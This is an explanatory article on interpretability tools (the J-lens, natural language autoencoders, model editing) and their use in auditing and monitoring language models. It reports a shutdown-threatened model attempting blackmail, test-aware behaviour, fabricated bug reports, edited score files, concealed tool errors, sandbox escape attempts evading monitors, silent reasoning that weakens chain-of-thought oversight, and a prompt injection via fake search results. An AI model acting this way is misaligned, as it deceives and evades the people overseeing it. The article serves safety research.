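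The objection is much weaker against intermediate steps. Anthropic computed the lens from ordinary text, then tested whether replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer about legs from "8" to "6". Neither animal's name appears in either answer. The test could have contradicted the prediction, and on some questions it did. For example, swaps of number words worked poorly, although their vectors came from the same formula as the ones for countries.

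Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. One answer is that a model could use one representation to name an animal and another to look up how many legs it has. Similarly, people who can name a chess opening can't necessarily play it. Hoel grants that the paper is interesting as a study of reportable information and how it may help with multi-step reasoning. That is most of what we need to judge a claim about "spider".

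### A buffer of upcoming words

A simpler deflationary view is that the lens shows a buffer of words the model may be about to say. The lens includes effects on later tokens, so it is bound to pick up some of these words. In Hoel's version, the J-space is just a fairly constant translation of internal processing into output that accumulates towards the last layers.

One of the paper's experiments fits this view rather well. The Anthropic researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and checked the readout at each comma. If the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at a time. If they were all animals, it contained nearly the whole list after the first few words, including words the model hadn't reached yet. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words. The researchers interpret this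 as the model focusing on a category. But a list of animals will probably continue with more animals, so a buffer of likely upcoming words would behave in much the same way.

Other experiments don't fit this objection. In one, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers, though the model was not about to write it. This might be only priming, since they found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

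In the next version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Priming doesn't explain this, because neither number was in the instruction or in the text that the model produced. Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared, so the model had apparently done the calculation while copying.

The lens's output is better described as words the model would say if the occasion arose than as words it will say soon. In the experiment with injected concepts, the researchers added "lightning" to the user's message, but the model didn't mention lightning until it reported what it had detected.

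Under either description, the word could also be an intermediate step. If a buffer only held words for later, replacing "spider" with "ant" in it wouldn't change the model's answer from "8" to "6". The view is a good reason to distrust a readout on its own, but it does little to explain the swaps.

### Vectors that span the whole stream

According to the Anthropic paper, the J-lens vectors together may span the whole residual stream, and its measurements suggest that they come close in the middle layers. If they do span it, every activation is a combination of J-lens vectors, so saying that "spider" lies in their span would be uninformative. *J-Space* likewise warns against treating J-space as a separate compartment of the model, and against mistaking J-space's share of the variance for a share of the dimensions.

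The J-space avoids this problem by allowing only about 25 vectors at a time, but that limit is looser than it sounds. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 6 × 10⁹⁹ ways to choose 25 of them, and some of those choices will fit part of almost any activation by chance. The figures for the J-space's size are meaningful only because the researchers compared J-lens vectors with equally large sets of random directions and counted the excess over the random sets.

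The critics are right that Anthropic hasn't discovered a new channel inside the model, because a swap acts on the same stream that carries grammar, position and everything else. The experiments instead support a claim about particular directions in that stream. The rotated vectors span exactly as much of the stream as the originals, but no attention heads copy them nearly as well.

### Surprising, true and useful

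Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. One is whether a result is surprising, which depends on what the observer already believed. The Anthropic researchers were surprised that vectors they had selected for verbal report also appeared in reasoning. An observer quoted by thezvi, known as j⧉nus, already believed in this kind of split from watching how models behave. Nanda fell in between, since he expected intermediate values to have directions but had no good explanation for why a concept became more prominent when a model was told to think about it than when it was told not to.

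The claim still needs evidence, but a good argument for expecting it to be true reduces how much. Suppose an experimental result is twice as likely if the model uses an intermediate step as it is if the model doesn't. Someone who starts at even odds ends up at 67%, and someone who accepts most of the objection and starts at 90% ends up at about 95%. But someone who is sure that the model must represent "spider" will also tend to believe any readout that displays it, even if the method is bad. They should also be especially concerned by the failure to replicate the arithmetic results on Qwen, because either that model does sums in some other way or the lens can miss a step that they think has to exist.

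A result can be useful without being surprising. Doctors know that every patient has a blood pressure, but they still need a cuff to measure it. The objection implies at most that some intermediate value exists. It doesn't establish what the value is on a particular run, which layer it appears in, or what happens if someone changes it.

Expected results are the best ones for checking an instrument. If we have good reason to think that a model computes 21 as a step toward 49, we can test whether a lens shows 21, and which lens shows it most reliably. It makes sense to use the lens on a prompt where nobody knows the steps only after this check.

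Such checks take little compute. Nanda's team used four short passages to fit a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The lens seemed to do reasonably well on their tests, though they hadn't checked it thoroughly.

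## Using such findings to investigate a model's behaviour

Once a lens has passed such checks, investigators can use it on questions they can't already answer, such as why a model did something odd. For example, a model might report a software bug that doesn't exist, or leave out most of what it found, and nothing in its writing explains why. If it took a relevant step without writing it down, investigators may still be able to read that step in its activations.

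Investigators have so far relied mainly on written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring models' chains of thought for signs that they intend to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, gives evidence that it is, reporting that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

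The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

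Monitoring only a model's actions does not fully replace examining its reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model), 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

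OpenAI's model card for Astra, quoted in the trade publication The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. They found a link between predicting text well and reasoning silently, and also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. Neel Nanda doesn't expect monitoring of written reasoning to work forever either, and wants tools that read a model's working memory as a complement and a backup.

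### Suggesting an explanation and confirming it

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model acted as it did, but less useful for validating them.

A tool for suggesting explanations can be useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong. Suppose a readout gives an auditor ten leads, each takes an hour to check, and one is right. That is a good result if the alternative was a week of guesswork. The standard is whether the tool suggests the true explanation often enough to justify the time spent checking the false ones.

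To confirm an explanation, investigators need a result that would be unlikely if a rival explanation were true, and that doesn't come from the readout that suggested the explanation. They can look for one by rewriting the prompt, intervening on the activations or searching the training data. If the explanation is about a motive, they also have to show that the relevant concept influenced the model's behaviour, since a model can represent that a document is fake without this affecting what it does.

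A model may be misbehaving even if the lens shows no sign of it. The Anthropic researchers don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they think a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it.

For either job, a tool also has to beat simpler methods. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older dialogue, one participant asks for projects that use interpretability to do something useful and compare interpretability with the alternatives. The obvious alternative for investigating a suspicious transcript is to have another language model read it.

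### The search results a model ignored

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes six case studies from audits of Anthropic's models. In one, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left these out of its reply and described interpretability advances it had invented.

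At a position inside the search results, the top of the J-lens readout was full of words like "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The researchers concluded that the model had left the results out because it recognised an attempted prompt injection. Someone reading only the transcript might instead suspect the model of protecting its maker.

Nanda was very impressed because this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading. He wants a way to find such words without inspecting every token by hand, and suspects that pasting the top ten words from every position into a language model's prompt would be enough.

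The case offers a lead but doesn't confirm the explanation. The readout shows that the model represented the results as fake, but it doesn't establish that the model omitted them for that reason. The explanation also doesn't account for the invented advances, since a model that distrusted its sources could have said so. The researchers could test the explanation by ablating the vectors for "injection" and "fake" and checking whether Opus 4.5 then reports the results. Of the six audit cases, they intervened only in the one about blackmail.

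### Unspoken awareness of a test

In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. The researchers applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it had written anything. The readout included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

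To test whether this affected the model's behaviour, they ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Normal | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Nanda finds the readouts fairly persuasive but is more hesitant about the ablation, because removing the vectors may only stop the model from writing "this is a test" in its reasoning. He thinks deleting those words from the model's output vocabulary could also have caused a substantial drop. The first row of the table is therefore weak evidence about hidden awareness. The second row has the same problem, because writing that it is in a test will probably change how a model behaves, whatever it represented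 internally beforehand.

He still expects part of the effect to be real, since the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. We can roughly check this. The model made no such statement in about 52 of the normal runs and about 175 of the ablated ones. If all 13 blackmail attempts came from those 175 runs, the rate was 7.4%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs is about 2%, so the missing statement probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

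This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they come from only six prompts. The unmodified model may also have failed to mention a test mainly on prompts that were less likely to elicit blackmail anyway. A better control would block the 28 words from the output and leave the activations unchanged. If blackmail became just as common, the ablation would provide no evidence about silent awareness.

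The ablated model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Awareness of the test is therefore at most one reason for its good behaviour.

The researchers also found a direction for fakery with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, with only a few active at once. The passages that most strongly activated this feature looked like ordinary scientific prose, but its J-lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature responded to hoax and April Fools' papers, and to the blackmail prompt, so the readout corrected the plausible but wrong label that the passages had suggested. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50, though it might also have made the words themselves harder for the model to produce.

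### Suspicious words with ordinary causes

The other four audit cases come from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to fabricate one | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't mention it | "hiding", "secret" |
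| Had a subagent approve an action, then treated this as a person's approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

The researchers could see from the transcripts what the model had done, so the readouts are mainly useful for judging whether it acted knowingly. In the third case, "hiding" appeared at the tool call, before the tool had returned anything wrong. The researchers attribute the word to the instructions, which presented tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word could have been misled into thinking the model planned to deceive.

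Nanda sees these cases as circumstantial evidence that the lens could help to monitor for hidden deception, but not as strong evidence that it is useful in practice. He suspects that such monitoring would produce many false positives.

### Models with a known hidden objective

Nobody knows the true explanation of an ordinary model's behaviour, so researchers also use model organisms, which are models they have trained to misbehave in a known way.

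One such model learned that reward models, which score responses during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. It also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The researchers read the J-lens at the start of its responses to three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as a multiplication problem, ones that touched on a bias, and ones that asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at some layers for all three kinds. The J-lens showed neither word in a version of the model without this hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model with the objective.

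Nanda was very impressed by this because earlier teams had taken a good while to work out the objective. But he warns that such training can leave a model thinking about its narrow subject all the time, which a real hidden objective might not do. The researchers also knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more prominent words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

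Another model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers first trained it on documents that described ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on real coding environments. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared when the response began with "I", but almost never in a normal model. These words were already common after training on the documents, before the model had been rewarded for any cheating. This suggests that at least part of the signal comes from what the model had read, rather than from an intention to deceive the user. Nanda isn't particularly impressed by the result, because he suspects this kind of broad misalignment is easy to detect.

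### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens gives an auditor a list of words but doesn't show how they relate to each other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that produces short prose explanations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone.

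In each training step, the verbaliser receives an activation h in the place where its prompt would normally contain a word, and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor, which consists of only the model's layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ. Training then adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a closer match. To measure success, the researchers divide the average error by the average squared distance between activations and their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If the average error is 0.3 and the average squared distance is 1, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. Their NLAs explained 60–80%.

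This objective does not require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. When they skipped this stage, some runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction. The stage keeps the text readable, but the verbaliser starts out imitating another model's guesses about plausible thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

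They also paraphrased explanations and translated them into French to check whether the two copies had developed a private code. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the wording carried a hidden message, but they made only a small difference.

### From a Russian reply to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations began describing the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. Across five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

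The model still answered in Russian when the investigators replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word "vodka" was not necessary, but a later part of the message could still have prompted the Russian. The training data provided more important evidence. Because the model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language, the investigators suspected that someone had translated prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples of this kind. This case comes the closest of those here to a complete investigation, because the data exist whether or not the NLA is accurate.

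In another case, the investigators rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at that value instead of at the tool's output. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model relied on its earlier calculation, since "ends in 91" features at the original problem outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

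### How the researchers checked the explanations

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the text never mentioned. The researchers had another model compare such claims with the text and found that broad themes were right more often than details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But this method only tests claims about the text, so it can't check an explanation that mentions a suspicion or a plan. The verbaliser is a full language model and could infer a likely thought instead of reading it.

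One way round this is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

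The edit avoids the problem with the blackmail ablation, because making the word "penalty" more likely doesn't by itself favour odd numbers. The demonstration is still fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 chooses an even number, and the experiment doesn't seem to work with the public version of the model.

The researchers had no ground truth for whether the model was aware of being tested, so they changed conditions that ought to affect that awareness. They read explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the transcript if any explanation described an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 sets of evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never said it was being tested. The rate rose when the researchers steered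 the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more like real use.

These results support comparing rates between conditions, but the rates themselves mean little, since reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would flag more transcripts. On the blackmail test, the model openly wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant sentence.

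### Giving the tools to an auditing agent

Reading explanations by hand is slow, so Anthropic has tested both tools with automated auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a variant of the model with the hidden liking for chocolate. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the variant knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. The technology site Noqta reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one. When it succeeded, it did so without seeing the training data.

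When the agent could search the early training data, it often found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect an odd habit with its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The Anthropic researchers then gave the J-lens to an auditing agent based on Opus 4.6 and had it judge 18 claims about what the model was thinking in six transcripts, including the Russian reply and the rigged calculator. The agent could request the top 25 words at any position, at one layer. Another model scored each judgement out of ten, half for the answer and half for the evidence. On four of the six transcripts, the agent did about as well as one with an NLA. On the Russian reply, it scored 6.0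 and the NLA agent scored 9.9, because no words related to Russia appeared before "vodka". On the even-number case, it scored 4.5 and the NLA agent scored 10.0. "Reward" appeared in the readout, but the agent couldn't tell from this whether the model suspected a test.

Nanda thinks this experiment is great because the lens takes much less compute than an NLA. Training an NLA for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens. But the answers used for scoring came from the NLA study, so the scores partly measure agreement with NLAs, and Nanda isn't confident enough in NLAs to be sure those answers are right.

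### Using the J-lens as a detector

Error rates matter much more for a monitor than for an auditor, because a monitor has to decide about thousands of transcripts, while an auditor can follow up a handful of leads. The Anthropic researchers turned the J-lens into a simple detector of test awareness. It takes the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words. They applied it to about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6, and an NLA had flagged 198 of these positions. The detector ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time.

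Flagged positions are so rare, however, that most of the detector's alarms would be false. Suppose the threshold is set so that the detector catches 80% of these positions and raises false alarms on 25% of the rest, which is realistic for a detector of this quality. It would catch 158 positions and raise about 23,000 false alarms, or nearly 150 for each correct one. The researchers present the detector as a proof of concept and expect that using more words and filtering the results with a language model would improve it.

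The labels are also a problem. Nanda calls the results fairly impressive but not conclusive, and points out that both methods depend on how the model represents words, so they could share errors. If the J-lens indicated awareness that the model hadn't expressed, he would think it moderately more likely that the model was aware.

Planted hints allow a stricter test. Researchers can ask the same question with and without a hint and record whether the answer changes, which doesn't depend on any readout. They can then check whether the J-lens predicts these changes better than a simple count of words in the transcript does.

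A word count is a demanding baseline because it needs no access to the model. If following a hint changes the model's writing style, a detector can succeed by picking up that change, and reading the activations adds nothing. The Anthropic tests don't show whether the lens would beat this baseline, because they compare it with other readouts, not with a simple analysis of the text.

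## Using such findings to correct or train a model

If researchers know where a model takes a reasoning step, they might be able to repair that step as well as monitor it, either by editing the weights involved or by training the model further. But knowing the location is a less reliable guide to repair than it sounds, and a successful repair is weaker evidence for the original finding than it might seem.

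### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. The tests used GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and 652 facts that the model stated correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rose to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499 / 0.922, or 54%. A large effect suggests that those activations carry the fact.

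To change a fact, they mainly used ROME, an editing method that adds a simple matrix to the output matrix W of one MLP:

W + ukᵀ

For an input x, the edit then adds (k · x)u to the output. ROME bases k on the subject, here the Space Needle, so the edit mostly affects inputs about it. ROME chooses u to make the model name a different city. The researchers scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

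The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely helped predict how well edits there scored, which is evidence against the idea that it is best to edit facts where the model stores them. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

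Part of the reason may be that almost every edit worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variance. In all these tests, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

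Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up a fact over several layers, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing finds where the information is during a normal run, which may not be where a change would have the most effect. Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

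### Edits at random places

A successful edit may also be poor evidence that researchers have found the part of the model responsible for a behavior. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" vector at these heads improved the model's answers much more than adding one at 16 random heads, which seems to show that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

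However, the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so they were probably poor wherever the probes were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched the result of training every head, although none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that rate held across the model, more than 200 single heads would do the same.

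Edits may work in fewer places for a specific step like "spider" than for a broad tendency like truthfulness. But an edit trained to produce a behaviour can probably do so even in places the model never used for that behaviour. To support a claim about where a step happens, researchers therefore need to show that edits at the proposed place work better than equally well-trained edits elsewhere.

### Facts recalled through several paths

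The more recent *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) helps explain why so many places work. It searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers each model needs to recall a fact, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first find the earliest layer at which the name's activation is sufficient. To do this, they copy the activation from one layer into all the later ones and check whether the model still answers "German". In one illustration, this works from layer 9. Next, they send the name through only some of the earlier layers and fill the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changes from "German" to "English", the model needed the skipped layers. Jumping straight to layer 5 fails in the illustration, but jumping to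 layer 4 and from there to layer 8 works.

For most facts, the models needed several layers, often with gaps between them. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to continue into later layers, they usually found at least one other set of layers that produced the right answer. These alternatives were longer and deeper than the paths the models use in normal runs, so they show what the layers can be forced to do, which may not be what they usually do.

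Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the earlier mismatch between tracing and editing. If recalling a fact takes several transformations, an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary one, regardless of where the model stores the fact. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a similar finding, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour.

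Editing one layer can, surprisingly, defeat all the alternative paths. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) attributes this to "overattention", in which edits by ROME and its successor MEMIT distort the model's attention in a way that suppresses the other paths without erasing them. This fits earlier research cited in the paper, where edited models went back to the original fact when given adversarial prompts. Suppressing a fact may be enough to update a model's knowledge, but not to remove something dangerous from it.

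### Edits that don't reach the second hop

A model can also fail to apply an edited fact to questions that depend on it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives the example of a model that has been edited to name the new prime minister but answers incorrectly when asked about the prime minister's party. According to the paper, this happens because the components used to reason about the fact are still connected to the old fact. It proposes first finding the circuit for the multi-step question, then updating the model only along that circuit.

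Storing a fact in more than one layer could cause the same failure. Suppose a developer edits an early layer that acts on the word "spider" so that the model says spiders have six legs. In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, the model may not arrive at "spider" until after that layer, and may then look up the number of legs in a later layer that still contains "eight". The edit would also leave any memorised link from webs to eight unchanged.

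A different architecture could avoid this. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and looks up facts in a shared memory. For every fact tested, in all five training runs, the model used the same memory location whether it was asked for the fact directly or needed it as the second hop. Suppressing that location on the first pass left recall at 38% to 94%, and suppressing it on every pass left recall at 2% to 46%. Since the model reads the same location for both kinds of question, an edit there should affect both, and knowing where a fact is would then be useful for editing it.

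### A first step that comes too late

Ordinary transformers can't return to an earlier layer within a forward pass. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that this causes some failures on two-hop questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first has to identify John Lennon. If it does so too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact that he was married to Yoko Ono.

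"Hopping Too Late" compared questions that models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. It used Patchscopes, which has a model describe an activation in a second prompt, to find the layer where the intermediate step first appeared. In Llama 3 8B, this was layer 8.9 on average for right answers and 11.9 for wrong ones. The first sign of important information moving to the end of the question came at layer 10.2 for right answers and 7.5 for wrong ones. So when the model answered incorrectly, it may have passed on its information before it had finished the first step.

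To test the diagnosis, they tried back-patching. They recorded an activation at one layer, then ran the same prompt again with that activation inserted at an earlier layer, so that the model could process it with layers it had already passed. They counted a wrong answer as corrected if patching between any pair of layers produced the right one.

| Model | Step appears, right answers | Step appears, wrong answers | Corrected by a patch at the subject | Corrected by a patch at the end |
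|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are less impressive than they look, because each wrong answer gets many chances to be corrected. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would do so 39% of the time. It would be better to compare the rates with those from random disturbances given the same number of attempts. The diagnosis also doesn't fit every model. In Pythia 6.9B, the step appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, yet this model had the highest correction rate.

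The pattern of successful patches is better evidence. Most of them inserted the activation into low layers, and inserting it into the highest layers never worked. We would expect this if the model needed more layers to finish. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work, and they expect written reasoning to be far more effective.

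### Building the repair into the model

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, partly agree with this diagnosis, but found that the intermediate step can also compete with the answer. They gave Llama 2 7B 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. The model answered 52.3% correctly, gave the intermediate step, such as Mozart's mother Maria, for 42.4%, and gave an answer like Mozart's own spouse, Constanze, for the other 5.3%.

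By their analysis, the upper layers at "mother" already contain information that strongly favours "Maria". When the model reads this information at the end of the question, around layer 28, the last few layers make "Leopold" somewhat more likely, but "Maria" even more so. The model has computed the right intermediate step but outputs it instead of using it.

Their repair, back attention, lets a lower layer read from higher ones. After an ordinary run, it computes

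B = softmax(h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d) h_high W_V W_O

where h_low contains the activations at the lower layer, h_high contains those from higher layers, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and the W matrices are new weights. The model adds B to the lower layer's activations and runs the layers again, which makes each token cost about 1.8 times as much. Unlike back-patching, back attention learns what to copy, so nobody has to choose a pair of layers for each question.

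Yu and colleagues first trained small models from scratch to add two-digit numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy and a two-layer model reached 92.5%. A one-layer model with back attention reached 93.8% with just over half as many parameters as the two-layer model, so running one layer twice can apparently replace a second layer on this task.

They then added the back-attention mechanism at layer 6 of five existing models and trained it on five datasets. SVAMP and MultiArith contain maths word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The table shows accuracy before and after, in per cent.

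| Model | Two-hop facts | One-digit arithmetic | SVAMP | MultiArith | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 → 47.8 | 72.7 → 97.0 | 55.7 → 69.3 | 21.1 → 88.9 | 65.1 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 → 42.7 | 74.6 → 98.5 | 56.0 → 70.7 | 30.0 → 86.2 | 65.4 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 → 37.0 | 49.3 → 92.9 | 44.3 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 52.8 | 62.0 → 86.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 → 40.1 | 51.9 → 87.4 | 63.0 → 71.7 | 26.1 → 47.2 | 71.5 → 87.8 |
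| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9 → 34.6 | 64.0 → 98.2 | 81.7 → 83.0 | 82.8 → 87.9 | 71.2 → 91.4 |

These gains are large, but the comparison isn't fair because the models with back attention were trained on each kind of task and the original models were not. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the questions, especially for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model, which started with the lowest score on two-hop facts. To isolate the effect of reading from higher layers, the researchers would need to train an equally large addition that reads only from its own layer.

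One example supports the diagnosis more directly. On the question about Mozart's mother's spouse, back attention had learned to copy information mainly from layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother" to layer 6 at the end of the question, which is the transfer that was missing according to the analysis.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a training method that Anthropic researchers call counterfactual reflection training. The method is based on the theory that a model reasons silently with representations of words it could say. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it reasons there, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

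Researchers took 10,000 tasks from the environments used to train Anthropic's models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku answered with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution (a document on how its models should behave) in its context. The researchers then trained Haiku to give the same answers without the principles. They trained it only on these answers, not on how to continue the tasks.

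The tests included no request for a reflection. In the first, Haiku had to write a progress report in 27 situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. The second used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a lawyer's fees. Another model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

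After training, the J-lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more prominently before Haiku had written anything. The researchers ablated the vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

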